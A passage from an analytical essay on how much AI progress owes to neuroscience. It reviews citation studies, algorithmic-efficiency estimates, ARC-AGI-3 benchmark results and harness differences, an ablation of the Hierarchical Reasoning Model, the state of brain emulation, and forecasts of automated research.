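A better example is elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method from DeepMind for reducing catastrophic forgetting. It draws on evidence that brains protect memories by making some synapses harder to change. After learning task A, a network learns task B by reducing

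L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ* is the value of parameter *i* after task A, Fᵢ estimates how much that parameter matters for A, and λ sets how strongly to protect such parameters. The formula penalizes changes to important parameters but lets the network change unimportant ones freely. It also follows approximately from Bayes' rule, with what the network learned from A as the starting point for B, so a statistician could have found it too. But fairly recent neuroscience led engineers to this method, and language models still have the problem it addresses.

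Hassabis and his co-authors concede that exchange between neuroscience and AI had become less common by 2017. Momennejad reports the same trend and links it to the fashion for ever larger models and companies' incentives to solve engineering problems. The six cases loosely fit this trend, since the two most recent, diffusion models and the transformer, seem to owe little to neuroscience.

### What AI papers cite

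Researchers have tried to measure this influence by counting citations. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, took about 77,000 papers on language technology from 1965 to 2022 and sorted their 3.1 million citations into 23 fields. A program assigned the fields from titles and abstracts with 86% accuracy. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Computer science's share rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020.

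They also calculated a diversity index, 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is each field's share of the citations. It is 0 if all citations go to one field, and 0.32 if 80% go to one and 20% to another. For citations from language-technology papers, the index fell by 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020. The paper's abstract gives a lower index value of 0.31, which appears to describe citations in the other direction, from other fields to language technology.

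AI as a whole shows a similar pattern. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) follows the field from 1950 using Microsoft's database of academic papers. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. On a project page about the study, Frank and colleagues mention a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". According to the blog post *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024), their chart shows that citations to psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and fell until 1990, a milder result than the post's title suggests.

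Citations can miss influence. Someone who uses a convolutional network today cites a recent paper on these networks, which may cite LeCun, and Hubel and Wiesel go uncited. Wahle and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the share of citations that stay within language technology rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. People also carry ideas between fields without citing anything, as Hinton and Hassabis could do after studying psychology and neuroscience. The 23 fields also don't include neuroscience, whose papers probably end up under biology, medicine or psychology.

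Citations can also exaggerate influence. Psychology's share of the citations outside computer science has risen. Wahle and colleagues think this is probably because developers use psychological models of emotion and well-being in applications, which may have nothing to do with how the underlying model learns. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of use more closely in 1,006 papers on language models and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite. Citation counts can't show whether psychology improved the models, because that would require removing the borrowed idea and measuring how much worse the model performs.

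### Compute, algorithms and data

Studies of training efficiency come closer to such a measurement. Ho and colleagues fitted a version of the scaling formula to results from about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their version, parameters and data count for more each year as methods improve. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. On that estimate, better methods had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as using about 22,000 times more compute, while actual training compute grew about a million times.

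By one estimate, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement in language models' predictions, and better algorithms account for 5–40%. The estimate averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding the factors. It covers only training on text and can't separate better algorithms from better data.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible for past progress. They trained small networks with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated the results to the amount of compute used in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the table calculates each improvement's share from the logarithm of its gain.

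| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs (a recurrent design from 1997) to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance of parameters and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, it was a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of only 7, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress, but their main model assumes that an improvement helps by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large scales. The figure of 352 is still a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had 29 million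 parameters.

Later work attributes more of the progress to data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7. Their runs were also small, and they warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models. They started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest item in Gundlach and colleagues' table. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, and describes all these estimates as very uncertain.

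None of these studies traces the improvements to their scientific origins, but the table gives a rough upper limit on brain research's share. Engineers developed the transformer for translation, and they found the better balance by fitting curves to training runs. Brain research can claim some credit for the remaining 12%. For example, normalisation has a precedent in the cortex, and two researchers in MIT's brain and cognitive sciences department helped to invent mixtures of experts, in which different parts of a network handle different inputs. Even if brain research got credit for every item in that row, it would account for about an eighth of the algorithmic gains.

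That limit applies only to improvements made after neural networks were in place. Every model in these comparisons already consists of artificial neurons, so the percentages exclude neuroscience's oldest and probably largest contribution.

The estimates also leave out reinforcement learning after the initial training, which has produced many of the recent gains. Momennejad notes that its basic idea, learning by trial and error, owes much to early twentieth-century psychology. But that idea was about a century old when it began to work well on language models. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes the change partly to new algorithms and partly to models having become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

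### The steps that remain

A list of past advances contains only steps that researchers managed to take. If human-level AI requires a result that neuroscience hasn't yet produced, that result can't appear in the list. The list would therefore look much the same whether or not such a result is still needed.

These six histories count against the broader claim that AI usually has to wait for brain research. If it did, we would expect long stalls that ended with a discovery about the brain. The clearest stall, the 23 years between LeCun's digit reader and AlexNet, ended with faster chips, more labelled images and better training.

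The declining share of ideas from neuroscience is harder to interpret. AI may need them less than it used to, or researchers may have stopped looking for them because scaling gave better results. McCaleb's case for funding brain-inspired AI assumes something like the second explanation, which a history of successful ideas can't rule out because it omits ideas that nobody pursued. The efficiency studies have a similar gap. They measure how well a model predicts text or answers fairly easy questions after one long training run, so a method that let the model keep learning for years afterwards would hardly affect the results.

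## What current systems lack and whether brain research can supply it

A record of past advances can't show what AI still needs, but the weaknesses of present systems give some idea. Those who think AI needs brain research usually point to things that people do well and AI does badly:

- learning from little data
- running on little energy
- coping reliably with unfamiliar tasks
- remembering things for years
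- learning continuously, without a separate training period

Engineers may still close such gaps in their own way, as they have already done with at least one that looked fundamental.

### Words heard and words read

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

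Children also see, touch and move. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. Over the some 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, that adds up to about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than the roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes in Llama's training text. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak, so vision can't explain the whole difference.

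Some of the model's training text is unnecessary. The best entries to the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, learned from at most 100 million words and beat some models trained on trillions in the organisers' tests. Those tests mostly cover grammar and simple comprehension. Neither the entries nor a 13-year-old comes near the broad knowledge of a leading model, which can draft a contract in four languages.

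Developers have mostly avoided this problem by finding or generating more data, but the gap is still very wide. It matters most in work that leaves little written record, where enough data may not exist.

### Twenty watts

A brain runs on about 20 watts. A leading 2023 chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, about 70 times as much, and a large model needs many chips.

The energy gap is widest in training. Training the enlarged model in the scaling example would take 24 megawatts for 100 days, or about 58 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the training run would use as much energy as about 16,000 brains do in that time. But developers train a model once and can then run thousands of copies.

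Whether a model in use needs more energy than a brain depends on the task. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which would power a brain for 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write the same answer, the model uses less energy than the person's brain. On longer tasks, a model can use much more. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI on puzzles and games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it paid $18,817 to run GPT-6 Astra once through a set of games. Even if only 1% of that price went on electricity, at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would power a brain for more than five years. The people who tried the games got through about nine in 90 minutes.

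Brain research could help reduce AI's power use, but human-level AI doesn't require that reduction, since an AI that does a lawyer's job is human-level even if it uses as much power as 70 brains.

### Games without instructions

Lake and colleagues used Frostbite to show how much more slowly AI learned a new game than people did. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the games ARC Prize used for Astra, turns a similar comparison into a standard test.

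Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the actions do by trying them, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They assume only that players understand basic concepts such as persistent objects, simple geometry, gravity and that some things on the screen pursue goals. These concepts are close to Lake and colleagues' list of "start-up software".

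The score depends on how many moves the player makes. For each completed level it is

(human moves / AI moves)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 20 moves and the model takes 40, it gets 25%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* adds that ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of attempts. A level finished with five times the human moves would earn only 4%. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count.

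The best score on ARC Prize's hidden set of games rose quickly in 2026:

| When | Model | Score, Standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March release, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rise wasn't steady. Two models tested after the launch scored 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Descriptions of the human baseline also differ. At the launch, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, while in September ARC Prize described it as the median of the players who completed the level. A median player takes more moves, so the later baseline is easier to match. The rescored 0.50% is therefore probably a better starting point than the 0.37% that The Decoder reported in March.

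In April the ARC-AGI-3 paper said that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" leading to major innovations were still well out of reach. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. But with OpenAI's own memory features switched on, Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, which it used to plan. These notes look very like the model of the game that Lake and colleagues had said a good learner should build.

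Scores on older versions of the test rose in much the same way. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The ARC-AGI-3 paper attributes the gains to models that work through a problem in steps before answering, a method that came from AI laboratories.

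Training on similar puzzles may explain part of these gains. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks. When it tested Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test, but the model's reasoning used the test's colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Developers could also have trained models on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-3, whose format and 25 sample games have been public since March.

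Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, gives some support to this suspicion. Ning found that Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning's tests came before Astra, so they can't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

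ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Nursing on a hospital ward has none of these features. Models have learned to handle one kind of unfamiliar task, but it is still unclear whether they can do so reliably in messier work.

### Why 99.9% isn't the comparable score

OpenAI also reported a score of 99.9% on the same games when it launched Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, sends its moves and controls what it can remember between moves.

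ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple setup, where the model writes notes for itself and sees them again on later moves. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use the memory features its developer built for it. With this harness, Astra's hidden reasoning carries over from one move to the next, and the system condenses old material when the record gets long.

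The scores of 0.50%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% all come from the Standard harness. Astra's 99.9% does not, so comparing it with any of them changes both the model and the test conditions. Many news outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW, as its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges.

Sol's results show how much the conditions can matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of letting Sol keep its reasoning and condense old material. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Three times 7.8% is only about 23%, so "tripled" fits better with Sol's 13.3% on the public games, and the 38.3% probably isn't comparable with the 7.8% either.

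A harness can also contain much human problem-solving. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mid-2026 models reach about 99% on the public games when a harness has them write each game's rules as a program and check it against what happens. ARC Prize has not verified that result. Its co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that the testers report them.

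By that rule the 99.9% is a legitimate result, and it may even be the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, since human players also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models or measuring progress since March.

### Memory that ends with the task

The two harnesses also give a rough measure of how much memory matters. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with its full memory features. With those features on and reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7%. So for these games, keeping its earlier work helped Astra more than reasoning more about each move. OpenAI's engineers built the memory features with software that stores and condenses text, without a new theory of memory.

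But this kind of memory lasts for only one task. Astra's parameters don't change as it plays, so nothing it works out will make it a better player later unless somebody saves the notes. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten abilities in 2025, GPT-5's total was about twice GPT-4's. Both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory, although nearly all the other scores had improved.

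Developers can reduce the problem by giving a model a file of notes that it can search. This works for facts, such as where a ward keeps its spare drip stands, but less well for skills. A nurse who has inserted a thousand cannulas has improved in ways that a beginner couldn't learn from notes. To give a language model that kind of skill, developers have to change its parameters, which risks catastrophic forgetting.

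Neuroscience is therefore most likely to help with lasting memory and continual learning. Every animal with a brain of any size has both, while AI developers have mostly worked around the lack of them. It is less clear whether human-level AI needs them, since good notes and monthly retraining may be enough for most jobs.

### Testing a design borrowed from the brain

Researchers can test whether an idea from the brain helps an AI system by removing it and measuring what changes, which is called an ablation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has been through an unusually thorough ablation. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the model in June 2025, inspired by the way different parts of the brain work at different speeds. In HRM, a slow module plans and a fast module works out details, and the two take turns until they settle on an answer.

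The model has only 27 million parameters, and its makers reported 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. When ARC Prize ran it on hidden tasks, as described in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it scored 32%, which is still impressive for its size. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 percentage points of HRM |
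| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points better |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Leave out all training tasks except those in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 altered copies of each task (rotated, recoloured and so on) instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The part of HRM modelled on the brain contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point lead over the transformer may overstate that part's value, because nobody tuned the transformer for the task and HRM used more computation. Most of the gain came from a loop around the whole model, which feeds the model's answer back in for another try. Training with this loop improved even the model's first attempt by more than 15 points.

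The loop is not clearly an idea from the brain, since ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier engineering design, already had something very similar. Still, the brain's circuits are full of feedback, and HRM's developers describe the loop as recurrent connectivity.

HRM also learned in a way that people don't. Each puzzle came with an identification number, and HRM had to learn which rule belonged to which number, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose number it hadn't seen in training. It trained on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, but not on the answers. *How to Train Your HRM* treats training on the test tasks as necessary because each task has an entirely new rule.

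Later work has mostly moved away from the brain-inspired part. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with a single, smaller network that repeatedly revised its answer. This Tiny Recursive Model did better than HRM and won the first-place paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (January 2026) cited two ablation studies, one by Jolicoeur-Martineau and one by Ge and colleagues, as showing that the separate modules were not the main reason for HRM's results, and it analysed HRM as one module in a loop. Its changes to HRM mostly gave the model more and better guesses, and none came from neuroscience. They raised HRM's accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

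A result from September 2026 points to the same conclusion, though it isn't a controlled comparison. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public tasks, compared with the 41% reported for HRM. Training and testing took a little over four hours in total on one chip. The designers gave the model each cell's position in the two-dimensional grid, had it predict several tokens at a time, and trained it on altered copies of the tasks. The 76% figure is the company's own, and the model is nearly three times the size of HRM.

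These results are evidence against one loose analogy with the brain, tested on one family of puzzles. They provide little evidence about continual learning, because none of the puzzles tests whether a model keeps an old skill after learning a new one. A better test of whether neuroscience can help would be to add a mechanism that brains use to protect memories to a model that learns for months, then compare it with the best model engineers can build without that mechanism.

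### How far brain mapping has got

Researchers who don't want to guess which features of the brain matter could try to copy all of it. Brain emulation would do this in three steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After its death they cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope.
2. **Interpret.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers then estimate how strongly each connection acts and how each type of neuron responds.
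3. **Simulate.** A computer runs all the model neurons together, ideally in a simulated body, and researchers compare the result with the real animal.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out this programme in a 2008 roadmap, when the only complete connectome was a worm's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews what has happened since, and Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* adds estimates of what comes next.

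| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Fruit fly | Mouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | About 300 | About 140,000 | About 70 million |
| Connectome | First in 1986, about ten by 2025 | Whole female brain in 2024, male brain and nerve cord in 2025 | One cubic millimetre of cortex in 2025, 0.2% of the brain |
| Cost | About $16,500 a neuron, or $5 million for the first | About $100 a neuron at recent prices, or $14 million | Estimates for a first complete map run from about $100 million to $21 billion |
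| What models reproduce | Some basic behaviours, in a simulated body | Responses to taste, and parts of feeding and grooming | Activity in pieces of cortex, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual area |

The range for the mouse is wide because expectations have changed. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. A single mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours to check. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, although elsewhere in his essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. His lower figures assume that new tracing software and ways of labelling neurons will replace nearly all the human checking.

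Recording has improved too. In 2008, electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once, and now they can record several thousand. Microscopes that detect glowing calcium sensors used to record a few thousand neurons and can now record about a million in the mouse cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate of data collection, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled, has risen about a hundredfold.

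The rate at which researchers can record neurons is still far too low. Sampling every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second. The best microscopes record a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 700 times fewer measurements. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Even in the worm, researchers have recorded at most about half the neurons, for a few minutes, with the worm held still. When it crawls, its head and body move so much that they can follow less than a third.

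In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a simulation of the whole fly brain from its connectome. When they sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. They hadn't trained the network to do this, so the wiring evidently contains a lot of information about behaviour. But they kept most of the simulated brain silent to stop it interfering, and the simulated fly can't walk, court a mate or learn.

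At the other extreme, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The simulation doesn't reproduce a real human brain, because the researchers inferred the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single neurons and gave each neuron between a tenth and a fifth of its real number of connections.

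### Why a wiring map isn't an algorithm

Biologists have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still can't fully emulate the worm. A simple model neuron shows what is missing. Let Vᵢ be the voltage of neuron *i*. At each small time step the computer applies

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + (Δt/τᵢ)(V₀ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

- V₀ is the resting voltage, to which the neuron drifts back.
- Δt is the length of the time step, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron drifts back.
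- sⱼ is 1 if neuron *j* has just fired and 0 otherwise.
- wᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i*.

If Vᵢ passes a threshold, the neuron fires and returns to rest. A connectome shows which wᵢⱼ are not zero and gives a hint of their size, because it includes the number of contacts between two neurons. It doesn't directly give their size, τᵢ or the threshold, and electron microscope images contain little of the chemical information that would help.

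The same wiring diagram could fit neurons that affect each other in different ways. Suppose it shows ten contacts from neuron A to neuron B, and B fires at 7 millivolts above rest. If each contact adds 1 millivolt, one signal from A makes B fire. If each adds half a millivolt, B doesn't fire. If the contacts are inhibitory, A makes B less likely to fire. Real neurons also respond to hormones and other chemicals that spread through the tissue, and most models leave these out. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. They want researchers to solve it first in small animals, by switching individual neurons on and off and measuring the effect on the others.

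The map has a more serious limitation for continual learning. It comes from a dead brain, so it contains the results of learning but not the rule that produced them, which is what an AI engineer needs. Comparing connectomes from two animals with different experiences might narrow down the rule, but researchers have to watch a living brain to see connections change. Schons lists such changes among the features any real emulation must have, along with hormones and some cells other than neurons, and says that no existing model has all the features on that list.

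Even with a perfect emulation of a brain, neuroscientists would still have to work out how it works. The developers of a language model can read and change every parameter and run the model as often as they like, but they still can't explain most of what it does. Neuroscientists with an emulated mouse would be in the same position. They would be much better off than with a live mouse and a microscope, but they would still have to find the part that matters and work out the principle behind it. Doris Tsao's programme at Astera looks for such principles without waiting for a complete emulation.

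An emulated human brain, by contrast, would be human-level AI even if nobody understood how it worked. It is also the most distant of these goals. Schons guesses that a good emulation of an insect or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years, a convincing mouse in the 2030s at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The 2008 roadmap also expected human emulation before the middle of the century, provided that models of electrical activity turned out to be detailed enough, which is still unknown.

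## How much of research could be automated

Schons's lower estimates for mapping a mouse brain assume that software will replace nearly all the people who now check traced neurons. Researchers disagree about how much of the rest of science AI could take over. Some expect it to do nearly all research, while others expect people to keep a large share, either because they think machines will be bad at it for a long time or because they think people shouldn't hand it over.

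### Forecasts of nearly full automation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the broadest claim. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many that share the work. A system might be able to do research without being able to defend a client in court, so PASTA could be narrower than human-level AI and might arrive earlier. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of PASTA at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by the end of the century.

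AI could meet this definition without making science much faster. If it could do every research task, but worked at a scientist's speed and cost as much as a scientist, it would change fairly little. Karnofsky expects a large effect because people can copy software, and the copies could work on making more and better copies.

In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (2016), Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, called for an AI system that could make biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) set a deadline of 2050 and divided the work into two goals. The first is an "AI Scientist" that does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes many discoveries. The second is an AI Scientist that also chooses its topics strategically and explains its methods and reasoning in publications.

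This claim is weaker than Karnofsky's because it requires AI to make only some great discoveries, and people could go on making others. In *When robots become researchers*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Kitano says that robots "aren't going to take over".

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that if "powerful AI" arrives, biology, including neuroscience, would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the following 5 to 10 years. He sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things. It would run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students.

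In 2024, Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. If it comes late, that won't be evidence for or against his claims about biology.

He bases the tenfold speed-up on how biologists made past discoveries. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

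Repeated success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist who makes one famous discovery gets more money and better students for the next. The delay with CRISPR is more persuasive, but we would also need to know how many other bacterial oddities someone could have studied for a whole career without an important result.

### The argument behind the forecasts

All three forecasts rely on something like the following argument, though none of their authors sets it out in full:

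1. Research consists of tasks, such as reading papers, guessing at causes, planning experiments and pipetting.
2. People do each of these tasks with a brain and a body.
3. Nothing prevents a machine from doing what a brain and a body do.
4. So machines could do all of research.

Penrose would reject step 3, but anyone who agrees with Deutsch about the universality of computation has to accept it, at least for the brain. However, the argument doesn't establish when automation would happen or how much it would cost. It would still be sound if the first robot that could do a neurosurgeon's work were built in 2300 and cost a billion dollars.

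It also leaves out tasks that depend on who does them. When a doctor approves a trial of a new drug, her signature counts partly because she is answerable if something goes wrong. A machine could do all the checking, but it can't be answerable in the same way unless people change laws and institutions. *AutoResearch AI* lists accountable sign-off among the parts of research that AI has been slowest to take over.

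### Four things that make a task hard to automate

Musslick and colleagues go through research task by task. They are hardly opposed to automation, since one of them is King, who led the work on the robot scientist Adam. They name four factors that make a task difficult for a machine:

- Availability and quality of inputs. To choose a research question, scientists draw on colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements. Much of this is hard to get, unreliable or in no form that a program can use.
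- Computational complexity. To find the best experiment, a program may have to search a space that grows exponentially. An experiment with 30 settings that can each be on or off has about a billion versions.
- Hardware complexity. To record from inside a brain, a machine needs the dexterity of a surgeon.
- Subjectivity of the goal. To choose between two scientific models that both fit the data, researchers may rely on personal preference, which nobody can easily turn into a target for a program.

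Progress on one factor can make up for a lack of progress on another. For example, programs that fit equations to data once searched through huge numbers of formulas. Now that data is easier to get and computers are faster, they can use learning methods that need more data but much less searching.

Musslick and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that discovery in cognitive science may be intractable, however much data researchers have. But this limit would apply to human scientists too, so it isn't a reason to expect them to keep an advantage over machines.

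The four factors apply to single tasks. The table extends them to the six research stages in two contrasting fields and gives the main obstacle at each stage.

| Research stage | Machine-learning research | Invasive brain recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Goal: researchers disagree about which weakness of a model matters most | Goal and inputs: the choice also depends on patients' needs and on what an ethics committee will allow |
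| Forming a hypothesis | Inputs: papers and code are easy to get, but many failed experiments go unpublished | Inputs: recordings cover few neurons, and laboratories store them in different formats |
| Designing an experiment | Complexity: there are far too many combinations to try, though many trials are cheap | Complexity: there are as many combinations, and each trial uses an animal or a patient's time |
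| Running it | Little, apart from the cost of compute | Hardware: someone has to open the skull and place the electrodes precisely |
| Analysing the result | Little, if the score measures what researchers care about | Inputs: the signals are noisy, and electrodes can shift |
| Checking and reporting | Goal: a program can repeat the run, but people disagree about whether the result matters | Hardware: a repeat needs new surgery |

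Choosing a question is difficult in both columns, but hardware is an obstacle only in the second. Brain recordings should become easier to use because neuroscientists have set up shared archives and common formats, but these don't help with the surgery.

*AutoResearch AI* (May 2026) describes much the same pattern in practice. Automation has advanced fastest in computational and formal sciences, where a program can read and check the results with little effort. Laboratory biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences are behind, partly because their experiments are slow and physical.

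### Judgments from 2024 that need revising

Musslick and colleagues finished their paper in August 2024, and parts of it are out of date. They wrote that closed-loop systems handled only particular steps, within a range of experiments and models that researchers had defined in advance. They already knew of a partial exception, the AI Scientist, and *AutoResearch AI* lists several successors. In research that needs only a computer, software now proposes the experiment as well as its settings, which the paper had treated as a future opportunity.

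They also wrote that most programs for discovering scientific models only rediscovered what people already knew. AI systems have since begun to produce new mathematics, so this is no longer true of all automated discovery. It may still be true of much of the search for laws in experimental data, which, unlike mathematical proof, depends on laboratory work.

Their views about robots and about the need for people to supervise the results have held up better. *AutoResearch AI* finds that current systems are strong at searching, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results, dropping bad ideas and dealing with the unexpected.

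### AI as a better way to search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer an economists' version of the partial view. They treat science as a search through enormous numbers of combinations, in which AI improves the search and human judgment directs it. By judgment they mean, roughly, the ability to see what actual and possible situations signify, practically and morally. It includes sensing what matters in context, weighing conflicting aims, guessing at causes and drawing analogies.

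Research might require judgment to choose which ideas to pursue. A team that can combine any of 50 existing ideas has 2⁵⁰ − 1 combinations to consider, or about 10¹⁵. Nobody can look through them all, so someone has to judge which few are worth a closer look.

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing the designs. They write a team's overall productivity as

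ω = α × β × γ × δ

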